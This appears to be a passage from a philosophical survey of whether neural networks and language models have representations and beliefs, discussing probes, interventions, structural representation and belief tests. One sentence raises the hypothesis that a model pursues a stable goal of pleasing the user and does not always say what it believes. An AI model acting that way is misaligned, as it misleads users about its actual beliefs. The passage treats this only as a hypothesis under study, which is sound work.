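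The second experiment varied the number of hidden units and used only two codes, the light measurements (now 61 per sample) and the serial numbers. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others, with three to ten, gave these average correlations:

| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Different sizes, both trained on light measurements | 0.93 |
| Different sizes, both trained on serial numbers | 0.93 |
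| One trained on each code | about 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell conclude that their measure is a robust criterion of similar content. Their results show convincingly that networks of different sizes can arrange their states in nearly the same way. The correlation of 0.3, which they attribute to shorter training, is less encouraging. If distances between states determined content, these networks would represent colours rather differently even though they had learned to sort them into the same five categories.

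Fodor and Lepore object that the measure does not concern content. Each dimension of a network's activation space is the activity of one unit, whereas a dimension of Churchland's space for faces is a property of faces. They argue that matching patterns of unit activity therefore does not match contents. Suppose Ann locates rocks by their hardness, colour and weight. Ben agrees with her on all three, but his space also has a dimension for how alive things are, and he thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Ann's whole space fits inside Ben's, but it is doubtful that they have similar concepts of a rock.

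This objection seems right, because states with different contents can have the same distances between them. One network could place the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle, like the circular features in language models, and another could do the same with the twelve hours on a clock face. The distances would all match, even though one set of states stands for months and the other for hours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by giving both networks the same colour samples, which connect the states independently of their geometry.

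### Clusters as vehicles

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that philosophers should be explicit about which things in a network carry content. He proposes that these vehicles are clusters of states, a view he had developed in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). As a network learns to sort its inputs, its hidden states often gather into groups. States in the same group differ, but they are close enough that the next layer receives similar inputs from them. Shea compares this to a digital computer, which may treat any voltage up to 1.4 volts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1.

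To find a cluster's content, Shea looks for a property that is shared by the inputs that produce the cluster's states, distinguishes them from the inputs that produce other clusters, and is relevant to the network's task. For example, NETtalk, a 1980s network, learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its hidden states formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants, a distinction that helps to identify individual sounds.

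Shea attributes contents to clusters mainly because they explain how networks deal with new inputs. A new input may produce a pattern that never occurred in training, but if the pattern falls into an existing cluster, the network will treat it like the familiar ones. This usually works only if the new input shares the relevant property. In a much-repeated but unpublished case, a network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed on a new batch. The original pictures with tanks had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to detect the light, and its clusters represented that instead of the tanks.

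A cluster can also misrepresent. If a new input is a consonant but falls into the vowel cluster, the network treats it as a vowel and will probably produce the wrong sound. The state is wrong because it belongs to a cluster whose content comes from other occasions.

Shea's theory undermines the first premise of the objection from shared content. The distances between states determine which states belong to the same vehicle, but they are not part of its content, which comes from the inputs and the task. A network with three hidden units and another with ten can therefore both have a cluster for vowels with exactly the same content, even if the two clusters are positioned differently relative to the other clusters in each network. For networks that do the same task on the same inputs, Shea treats a close match in distances as strong evidence of shared content but does not require one.

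The theory is harder to apply to language models, whose states often vary smoothly instead of forming separate clusters. Shea allows for finer distinctions within a cluster when later processing depends on them, and he does not claim that every network has clusters. His theory also takes the contents of a network's outputs as given, because in these networks the designers decide what the outputs mean.

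A further difficulty is that Shea's theory doesn't allow two clusters in the same layer to have exactly the same content, since each stands for something distinctive. Houghton and colleagues found that language models encode the difference between nouns and verbs partly in a different way for each word. If the verb uses of "walk" and "run" formed separate clusters, the theory would give them the contents "walk, as a verb" and "run, as a verb". These contents differ, but they share a part, which would be enough for a generalisation about verbs.

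### When relations between states mirror relations between things

The arrangement of states may still contribute to content in another way, as it does on a map. The dots for Paris, Lyon and Marseille represent the cities, and the distances between the dots represent the distances between the cities. Philosophers call this structural representation. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) argued that, on one account of how neural networks compute, their states must get their contents through this kind of resemblance.

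The usual way to make "resemblance" precise is to define a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose four internal states stand for years:

| State | Position | Year |
|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | 1066 |
| q | (2, 0) | 1492 |
| r | (2, 3) | 1492 |
| s | (4, 1) | 1789 |

Let R be the relation "has a smaller first number than", which holds between states, and let R′ be "is earlier than", which holds between years. If f(x) is the year that state x stands for, the mapping f is a homomorphism if, for every pair of states x and y,

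R(x, y) if and only if R′(f(x), f(y))

The table passes this test. For instance, p has a smaller first number than q and stands for an earlier year, 1066 rather than 1492. q and r have the same first number and stand for the same year. If we swapped the years for p and q, the mapping would fail, because p would have the smaller first number but stand for the later year.

An isomorphism is stricter, because each state must also stand for a different thing. The table is not an isomorphism, since q and r both stand for 1492. Mallory writes in *Formats of representation in large language models* that he originally defined structural representation by a partial isomorphism, which can leave some items out but still doesn't allow two states to stand for the same thing. Corey Maley argued for homomorphism instead in *Structural representation is analog representation* (2026), and Mallory now agrees,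 since there is no reason to forbid redundancy. Because a homomorphism allows vehicle variation, a model could use q for 1492 in a biography of Columbus and r in a history of Spain, and both states would still come after p and before s.

Mallory and Maley still disagree about whether structural representation differs from analogue representation. An analogue system is one whose states mirror some order in the things they represent, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer mirrors temperature. Maley thinks structural representation is no different. Mallory says it also requires computations that use the relations between states. Suppose two rooms each have a thermometer that controls only that room's heater. The two heights mirror the two temperatures, but nothing uses the relation between them. If a device compared the heights and opened a vent when one was greater, the difference in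 height would represent the difference in temperature.

Mallory includes this requirement because it is easy to add relations to a system without adding anything that responds to them. In the table above, the second numbers also put the states in an order, with r above s, and s above p and q. If mirroring were enough, that order would represent anything with the same order, such as the heights of some buildings. The requirement rules this out unless a later computation responds to the second numbers.

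According to Mallory, a single language model can represent things in several formats. Token numbers are often only names, so token 501 need not be closer in meaning to token 500 than to token 9,000. Directions in activation space can have an analogue format. Attention heads make structural representation possible because they compare vectors from different positions. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into one vector and have no operation that compares the vectors for individual words.

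A language model could use a fixed code for its tokens and something quite different in later layers. The attention calculation shows that a model can respond to relations between its states, but it doesn't show which relations between things, if any, those relations stand for.

### Whether the structure reaches the world

Many language models have learned only from text, so their states might reflect only relations between words. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. It can send plausible messages about coconuts, but Bender and Koller think it has no way to connect the signals with coconuts.

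Structural representation is a possible answer, because relations between words might mirror relations between things closely enough to provide the connection. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' states for colour terms with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Terms for similar colours tended to have similar states, though the match was modest. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in language models' states along which events were ordered roughly by date, and others that tracked places' locations.

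Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that this is not enough. With so many relations inside a network, some will mirror relations in the world by coincidence. Others may mirror the world only because text does. The words "turquoise" and "navy" appear in contexts that partly reflect how the colours look, so a model could form something like a map of colours from those contexts alone.

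Williams therefore asks whether later processing responds to the relation between the states, and whether the model succeeds because that relation matches one in the world. Some evidence on the first question comes from Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector that turned the state for a country into one for its capital. The same vector worked for many countries, so adding it to a state for China moved the model's answer towards "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the result suggests that models use at least some relations between vectors.

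What counts as success for a model depends on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write "Warsaw". Answering "Warsaw" would then be a success for a model whose task is to predict text, but a failure for one whose task is to give true answers. Drawing on Shea's later theory of function, Williams thinks the task depends on what training rewarded. Early training rewards predicting the next token, while later training often rewards answers that people judge to be helpful or honest.

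Even a model that only predicts text might represent the world to help it do so. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the world and the text differ. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney". Researchers could change a model's states to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the pattern of words, and see which change improves its performance more.

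Nobody had run this test when Williams wrote, but Yida Chen and colleagues had come close in 2023. They shifted two models' states for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the country each city was in. This suggests the models used the spatial information. But Chen and colleagues did not make a matching change to the pattern of words, so they could not show which of the two structures explained the models' success.

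The Othello network is a clearer case, because changing the internal states that correspond to the board changed the moves it predicted. But a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas no text determines where Canberra is. The result shows that a network trained on symbols can use a structure the symbols never describe directly, but it doesn't show that the network can represent anything the symbols leave undetermined.

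Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models are models of the text they were trained on. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, thinks they represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions that their makers construct. These claims concern the model as a whole, so some of its internal states could still represent things in the world. In the example of the tablets from a lost civilisation, the algorithm modelled the tablets, but it could have a state that carried information about the harvest.

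The question of text-only learning also applies to fewer models than it used to. Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back on their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models increasingly process other kinds of input and use tools. Images and tools give a model more tasks in which success depends on the world as well as on the wording of a text, but they do not settle what a particular internal state represents.

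### What convergence between models shows

Researchers now compare much larger networks with a method like Laakso and Cottrell's. They give two models the same inputs and measure whether inputs that produce similar states in one model also do so in the other. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that the match grows as models become larger and more capable, even between language models and image models. To explain this, they proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that the models are all approximating the structure of one underlying reality.

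If this were right, it would be a strong reply to the objection from shared content, since capable systems would tend towards the same relations among their states. Landau and Keren accept that models may organise information in similar ways, but deny that this fixes what their states represent. Agreement between two models does not solve Fodor's disjunction problem, because the models could be making the same mistake or sharing a broader content. The evidence also fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

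Part of the convergence may come from how it was measured. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 paper by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but a more modest, local agreement remained.

Researchers also disagree about how to compare models, and *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that there are too many competing measures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that comparing patterns of similarity can lead researchers to incorrect conclusions about mechanisms, even when the patterns match well. This may explain some of the conflicting results about whether deep networks process images as primates do.

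Landau and Keren recommend studying what a model's states enable it to do, instead of asking in the abstract whether states converge. If two models seem to share a content, researchers could change the matching state in each and see whether the same abilities suffer. They could also look for inputs that produce the state when the supposed content does not hold, and check whether both models make the corresponding mistake.

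## Use and error: what separates a representation from a correlation

A person's heart rate carries information about their excitement, but we wouldn't say the heart has made a mistake if it is racing only because the person has been running. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) treats information as whatever one can learn from an event's causes, so information is always true, while a representation can be false. On this usage, a liar misrepresents the world but doesn't give false information.

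A neural network can also carry information that it never uses. Suppose a network takes a number, copies it into its first and third hidden units, and leaves the second at zero. Its output is

output = (0 × unit 1) + (2 × unit 2) + (1 × unit 3)

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units. If the input is 5, the hidden state is (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. A probe could read the input perfectly from unit 1, but the output would be the same whatever unit 1 contained. Real networks also have many dimensions that could carry information without affecting the output. In each feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden numbers feed into only 768, so changes along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions don't affect any later computation.

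### What calling a state a representation should explain

Use doesn't seem to be enough either. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the current in the wire carries information about the visitor, and the bell rings because of the current. We can explain all of this by the button closing a circuit. Adding that the current represents a visitor seems to explain nothing more.

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations are like this. To meet his "job description challenge", anyone who calls a state a representation must say what it does as a representation, beyond having causes and effects. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey considers vacuous.

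The doorbell meets all three conditions of the weakened sense, since a short circuit can ring the bell when nobody is there. Meeting them therefore doesn't answer Ramsey. A defender also has to show that describing a state by its content explains something the wiring diagram doesn't.

Yetman argues that content explains robust behaviour, which is behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. A purely physical explanation would differ for each route, but the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are explain all of them. For language models, the rival explanation is that the model works like a look-up table, which stores an output for each input. Such a table fails on any input it doesn't store. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12.

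Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that is evidence against the view that language models only use look-up tables. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. They then gave every code a different name but kept the colours' positions relative to one another. The score was 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. The model is unlikely to have memorised the altered pairs, so it must have used the relations between colours.

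In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues more generally that the states of neural networks meet Ramsey's demand. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so the number of possible photographs of that size is 256 to the power of about 1.5 million. No system could store a response to each one, so Poldrack concludes that anything that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world. The argument explains why a successful network must exploit regularities, but not which of its states we should describe as having content.

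Behaviour can't settle that question either. In Yetman's example, a driver who finds a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map or may just have turned right at every corner, and we have to look inside to tell which.

### Harding's tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding (2023) turns three conditions on representation into tests for language models. These are much the same as the conditions of the weakened sense. Harding divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which computes the activation vectors, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. She then asks whether the vectors represent some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.

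To test whether they carry the information, a researcher trains a probe on some inputs and tries it on others. The information that the states carry about the property is

I = H(property) − H(property, given the state)

where H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit before we look at the state. On average, a probe's prediction loss on new inputs cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the states carry at least 0.8 bits.

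A failed probe shows little, because another probe might have succeeded. A successful probe can also mislead. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the states of a LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well until the researchers tried them on negated versions of the statements, where some did worse than chance. Yetman replies that a state that carries information about something correlated with truth also carries information about truth. This is correct, but it means a probe alone cannot show which of the two the state represents.

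To test for use, the researcher changes a state so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream part uses the state, so Harding requires the change to have these effects on every plausible probe. The output should then get worse in the way expected from losing information about the property. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Without the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it would still be distinguishing singular from plural. The output should also stay the same for inputs where the property is irrelevant. If it gets worse there too, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

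A researcher can test for misrepresentation by trying to correct a mistake. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that its internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word, according to Harding. If the model did not represent word class at all, its states would carry no information about it in any sentence.

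However, the correction might work by pushing the model towards judging any sentence grammatical. One way to check is to make the same change to "John waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" really is a verb. If the state stands for word class, the model's judgement of this sentence should get worse.

Harding presents her tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, and two properties may be so closely correlated that a researcher cannot change one without changing the other. She allows that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the state represents. She also warns against the common shortcut of copying in the state from a different sentence. This shows what the model would have done in that other state, and that state may itself have been wrong.

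### Whether representations must be capable of error

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, but does not claim that all of them are necessary. The conditions are that the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Unlike Harding, Yetman does not require that the state can misrepresent.

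Yetman concludes that misrepresentation need not be a condition for representation, because it does not explain failure by itself. Error and failure often occur without each other. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

The examples show that a mistaken state can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. But they work only if a map can be wrong. The second map misrepresents the side streets, even if the driver never turns off the highway. Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and Yetman's maps meet that requirement. Without that requirement, a state that responds to horses and to cows at night could count as correctly representing "horse, or cow at night".

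Yetman's other objection to Harding is more persuasive. Harding's tests apply to one task at a time, but a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any part of the city to any other. If a state represents something only relative to a single task, the representation explains little about what the system will do in other tasks.

### Interventions that create their own effects

The tests for use and error both depend on interventions, which can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose the input to the three-unit network is 1, so its hidden state is (1, 0, 1). To make the network behave as if the input were 5, a researcher replaces only the average of units 1 and 2 with its value for input 5. This raises the average from 0.5 to 2.5 by adding 2 to both units. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is (2 × 2) + 1 = 5.

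In normal operation, unit 1 has no effect and unit 2 is always zero. The intervention moved information from unit 1 into unit 2, so the researcher only seems to have found the direction that carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They searched for a direction that carried the order of the names in a feed-forward block that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a chosen effect on the output. Copying the learned direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, while copying the block's whole state increased it by 8%.

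Without the part that had no route to the output, the learned direction reduced the preference by only 13.5%. A second direction, learned in the main state that passes from layer to layer, reduced the preference by 141%, which means that on average the preference switched to the wrong name. Without its disconnected part, this direction still reduced the preference by 128%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject good directions. They apply it to the small network's unit 3, which plainly carries the input. The check counts part of unit 3's direction as disconnected because a fall in unit 2 can cancel a rise in unit 3. With that part removed, copying the rest from an input of 5 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

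That figure depends on whether we restore the vector's original length, because removing part of a direction shortens it. Wu and colleagues do not restore it. Restoring it gives an output of 5 for both unit 3 and the misleading direction, while leaving it shorter shrinks both effects. So the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and a modified form of the objection still holds.

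Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because a dormant pathway is a real feature of a network. They are right that the pathway is real, but whether a state represents something depends on what later processing does with it when nobody intervenes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. They prove that if we split a state into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. In the small network, changing the input from 1 to 5 has these effects:

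| Part of the state copied | Change in output |
|---|---|
| What units 1 and 2 have in common | +4 |
| The difference between units 1 and 2 | −4 |
| Unit 3 | +4 |
| The whole state | +4 |

The effects in the first two rows normally cancel. An intervention on one of them alone prevents this.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions often have larger effects than the whole state. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as switching to the other review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects. A large effect is therefore not good evidence that the network itself uses a learned direction.

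This comparison would expose the misleading direction in GPT-2, since copying the whole block had the opposite effect. But it can miss other cases, such as the small network, where the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Researchers can reduce the risk by finding directions without using the output, as Nanda and colleagues did when they trained their Othello probes on the board.

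### How a function could fix content

Even a sound intervention leaves open what a state represents. Suppose a language model chooses between "is" and "are" using a state that tracks whether the first noun in the sentence is singular or plural. In 95% of training sentences, the first noun is also the subject. But in "The twins' mother", the first noun is plural and the subject is singular, so the model wrongly continues with "are". The state may have misrepresented the subject or correctly represented the first noun.

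Shea's theory offers a way to decide, because it holds that a state's content depends on a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system exploits to perform a function. He defines a function as an outcome that the system produces robustly and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. Here the function is to predict the right verb. The first noun's number helps with this only when that noun is the subject, so the subject's number explains the model's success. The state therefore misrepresents the subject's number in the sentence about the twins.

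Training can serve the same role as natural selection because it strengthens whatever reduces error. At each step, an algorithm measures the error in the network's prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares this with the evolution of the heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so only the pumping is the heart's function. By the same reasoning, researchers who want to know what a state represents should examine what training selected it for, as well as what it correlates with now.

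This may not always give a definite answer. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with a brain area that responds strongly to faces. As Poldrack recounts, the area also becomes active when bird-watchers look at birds, so it may be specialised for faces or for anything a person has learned to tell apart. These explanations are hard to separate because people are experts on faces.

A reader's comment on the dialogue suggests ignoring history and looking at predictions. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and enters a state that makes them confidently predict that a torch will reveal a horse. They are wrong, whatever evolution selected for. If they had expected a horse or a cow with equal probability, the state would have meant "horse, or cow at night". This approach suits language models because researchers can compare their predictions with the actual text. But many states contribute to each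 prediction, so tracing a mistake to one of them would still require an intervention like Harding's.

### Whether training selects for words or for the world

Language models initially learn to predict text, which raises a further question about function. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, considers three possibilities. Existing theories of representation might apply to AI systems unchanged, which it considers unlikely, or they might apply with adjustments. AI systems might also need a new theory, which could turn out to be an adjusted version of the old ones or could undermine the use of cognitive science methods to study AI.

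The abstract identifies two obstacles to adjusting existing theories. Models get their information about the world through texts and photographs that people made, and training may select states because they track what people represent rather than how things are. If so, a model's states would represent human representations.

Learning about the world only through text is the lesser obstacle to representing it. A historian who knows Napoleon only from documents can still have false beliefs about Napoleon, and not just about the documents. What training selects for is a harder problem, because training on prediction favours matching the text even where the text is wrong. In Williams's example, Poland's capital has moved but most writers have not noticed, so training would favour the old capital.

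But a network's function of predicting words can give one of its states the function of tracking something else. The heart pumps blood to supply the body with oxygen, and both are its functions. Similarly, the Othello network has to predict the names of squares, and the position on the board explains which names can come next. A state that tracks the board reduces the network's errors by doing so. The same could be true of ordinary text wherever facts about the world explain what people write.

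Later training can also change the standard, for example by rewarding code that runs, so a state's function may depend on the stage of training that shaped it. This favours adjusting existing theories, but researchers then have to work out the function of each state separately. Harding avoids this by letting the researcher stipulate the task, and Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text.

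### How a context-dependent state can be wrong

If a state's content varies with context, we need to know what would count as a mistake in each context. A researcher can look for mistakes as follows:

1. Fix the context by something other than the state in question.
2. Use other cases to establish what the state should track in that context.
3. Find a case where the state does not match what it should track.
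4. Check that the output goes wrong in the corresponding way, and that correcting the state corrects the output.

Suppose it is Black's turn and the Othello network's value for square D4 is +1, meaning "mine", but the disc there is white. The network should then predict moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. On White's turn, the same value would be correct. The colour that +1 stands for depends on whose turn it is, but on any given turn the value is either right or wrong.

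A harder case arises when a prompt arranges familiar words in a layout the network has never met, because training cannot have selected the state for "apple" to stand for its position there. Harding says it is unclear whether learning within a prompt can establish a function, but evolution provides a model of how it might. A cuttlefish can match its skin to gravel that none of its ancestors ever saw, and it can get the match wrong, because selection favoured matching whatever lies underneath. Similarly, if training selected a mechanism for placing words near their neighbours in any layout, a state that puts "apple" far from its neighbours would be a mistake.

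### When every failure becomes a new context

This method becomes worthless if we can add contexts after seeing the results. Suppose a direction ranks the true answer above the false one for seven questions and below it for three. We could call the seven questions one context and the three another, and say that the direction stands for truth in the first and falsehood in the second. The direction would then never be wrong, but we would have learned nothing about the network.

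The language model BERT is a more realistic example. Yetman describes research showing that when BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another, it often just checks whether the second reuses words from the first, so it is liable to accept that "The judge paid the lawyer" follows from "The judge was paid by the lawyer". This shortcut gives the right answers on many standard tests. "Reuses the same words" describes what BERT's states represent on both those tests and harder ones, and it predicts which new sentences BERT will get wrong. That makes it a better description than saying that the states represent logical consequence on the standard tests and something else on the harder ones.

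Some restriction to a context is legitimate. As Yetman points out, nobody would judge a person's talent for making friends by testing it on jellyfish. But researchers need to be able to identify the context without first checking whether the state was right, and they should test their description on new cases. Harding makes a similar point about probes, since success on new inputs distinguishes a real pattern from a list of coincidences.

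The network itself must also respond to the difference between contexts, as the driver does when the dashboard button is down. If a direction's content depends on the model's role, changing the part of the state that carries the role should change how later layers use the direction. The case for representation is also stronger if the distinction was useful in training, as it was for the Othello network, because the legal moves depend on whose turn it is.

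The idea that Gemma's factuality direction stands for "correct for the current role" meets some of these requirements. A reader can usually tell from the conversation which role the model is playing, and the probe's output swung back and forth as the model changed sides in a scripted argument. But if the probe's output is the only evidence for what counts as correct for a role, no result could show that the description is wrong.

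### Applying the conditions to four cases

The experiments differ most in what they show about use and error. Some of the evidence for error comes from deliberately making a state wrong. When researchers changed a disc in the Othello network's internal state, the state no longer matched the game, and the network predicted moves for the altered board. This shows that the state can misrepresent the board, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

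| Case | Carries information | Later processing uses it | Can be in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word–class interaction | Yes. Probes for individual words can still tell nouns from verbs after researchers remove the shared class direction. | Not tested. | Not tested. Researchers could try to correct the state for a word that a model has misread. |
| Factuality direction in Gemma | Yes, for general questions. For questions about the topic of some conversations, the ranking of answers reverses. | Not tested for the direction in the main results. Pushing along a related direction changes the answers, in opposite ways in different conversations. | Unclear. It depends on whether the direction stands for truth or for what is correct in the current role. |
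| Othello board state | Yes. Probes identify "mine" and "yours" almost perfectly. | Yes. Changing the state changes the predicted moves to fit the altered board. | Yes. The actual board provides a clear standard, and a false board state leads to illegal moves. |
| Circular and curved features | Yes. Position shows the day, the month or the number of characters in a line. | Yes, for days and character counts. Moving the state changes the answer or the predicted line break. | Yes, when researchers move the state. In the line-break errors that inserted symbols cause, the fault may lie in how attention heads read the count. |

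## What it would take for such representations to be mental

The Othello network's board state carries information about the board, guides the network's predictions and can be wrong, so it is a representation in the weakened sense. But few people would say that the network believes there is a white disc on D4. Beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, as when someone who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. The content of a belief is a whole proposition, which can be true or false, rather than a single concept such as coffee. Many philosophers add that a belief has its content whether or not anyone interprets it, whereas a fuel gauge would indicate nothing if nobody had a use for its readings.

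None of these requirements is the same as consciousness. People in dreamless sleep still believe that Paris is the capital of France, and a stab of pain is conscious without being a belief. If a network had beliefs, that would not settle whether it experienced anything.

### Representation without belief

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take five conditions from leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

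| Condition | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about the world. | Probes can read the Othello board from the network's states. |
| Causal powers | The state affects what the system does. | Changing the board state changes the predicted moves. |
| Ordinary reasoning | The state affects behaviour in ways that resemble everyday reasoning. | Some networks track the hidden process behind the data they see. |
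| Structure | Relations between states mirror relations between things. | Models' states for colour terms partly match the way people see colours. |
| Selection | Something like evolution gave the state its role. | Training strengthens whatever improves the model's predictions. |

The evidence on reasoning comes closest to showing belief. Suppose a machine switches between two hidden settings and prints A more often in one and B more often in the other. The best way to predict the next letter is to track how probable each setting is. Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of hidden processes and found that the activation vectors formed the geometric pattern that such probabilities would form, even when it was a fractal. These states resemble degrees of belief, since they are graded, draw on all the network's input so far and concern something that never appears directly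 in the data. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work in which networks performed well on a task with internal models that were only partly coherent.

They conclude that language models do have representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Under interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whereas under representationalism it needs internal states that play the right part in producing that behaviour. Coding agents seem promising candidates under interpretationism because they divide a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans. However, users set the agents' goals, and the agents' behaviour may come from separate tendencies that different prompts trigger. It is also not yet clear whether models' representations play the part in producing behaviour that representationalism requires.

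Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. The second response is hard to test from the model's answers alone, because almost any inconsistency would fit it. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, a system with no beliefs could have many states that represent in the weakened sense.

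### One degree of belief behind many answers

Newer evidence suggests that instability is less of a problem in more capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and asking for a decision or offering a bet in others.

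They then tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, their rule is equivalent to:

odds of acting = A × (odds of belief)^B

A and B can differ between prompts, but within a prompt they are the same for every case. Suppose A is 4 and B is 2 for the prompt about testing a patient. If the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill is one third, the odds of illness are 1/2 and the odds of recommending a test are 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the model recommends it half the time. At a degree of belief of 20% it recommends the test 20% of the time, and at 50% it does so 80% of the time. The rule matters because a single number could encode any set of answers if researchers could decode it however they liked.

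Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 at ranking cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case brought no detectable improvement.

For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that capable models have something like beliefs, at least about questions of these kinds. It is weaker evidence of desires, because many of the prompts told the model what to aim for. A representationalist would also want to know whether any internal state corresponds to the hidden number, which Smolin and Wilder did not investigate. They also tested the model only in its usual role. When they let a model reason for a while and then generated several continuations from the same point, they found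 that its beliefs had changed during the reasoning, so some beliefs may belong to a particular run and not to the model in general.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose standards for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** The state should usually be right about questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as where Paris is.
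- **Coherence:** Its verdicts should fit together. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading the state should work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job applicants.
- **Use:** The model should rely on the state as it would on a belief. If researchers make the state for "umbrellas keep people dry" false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

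Accuracy and use roughly match Harding's tests for information and use, but her tests have no counterpart to coherence or uniformity.

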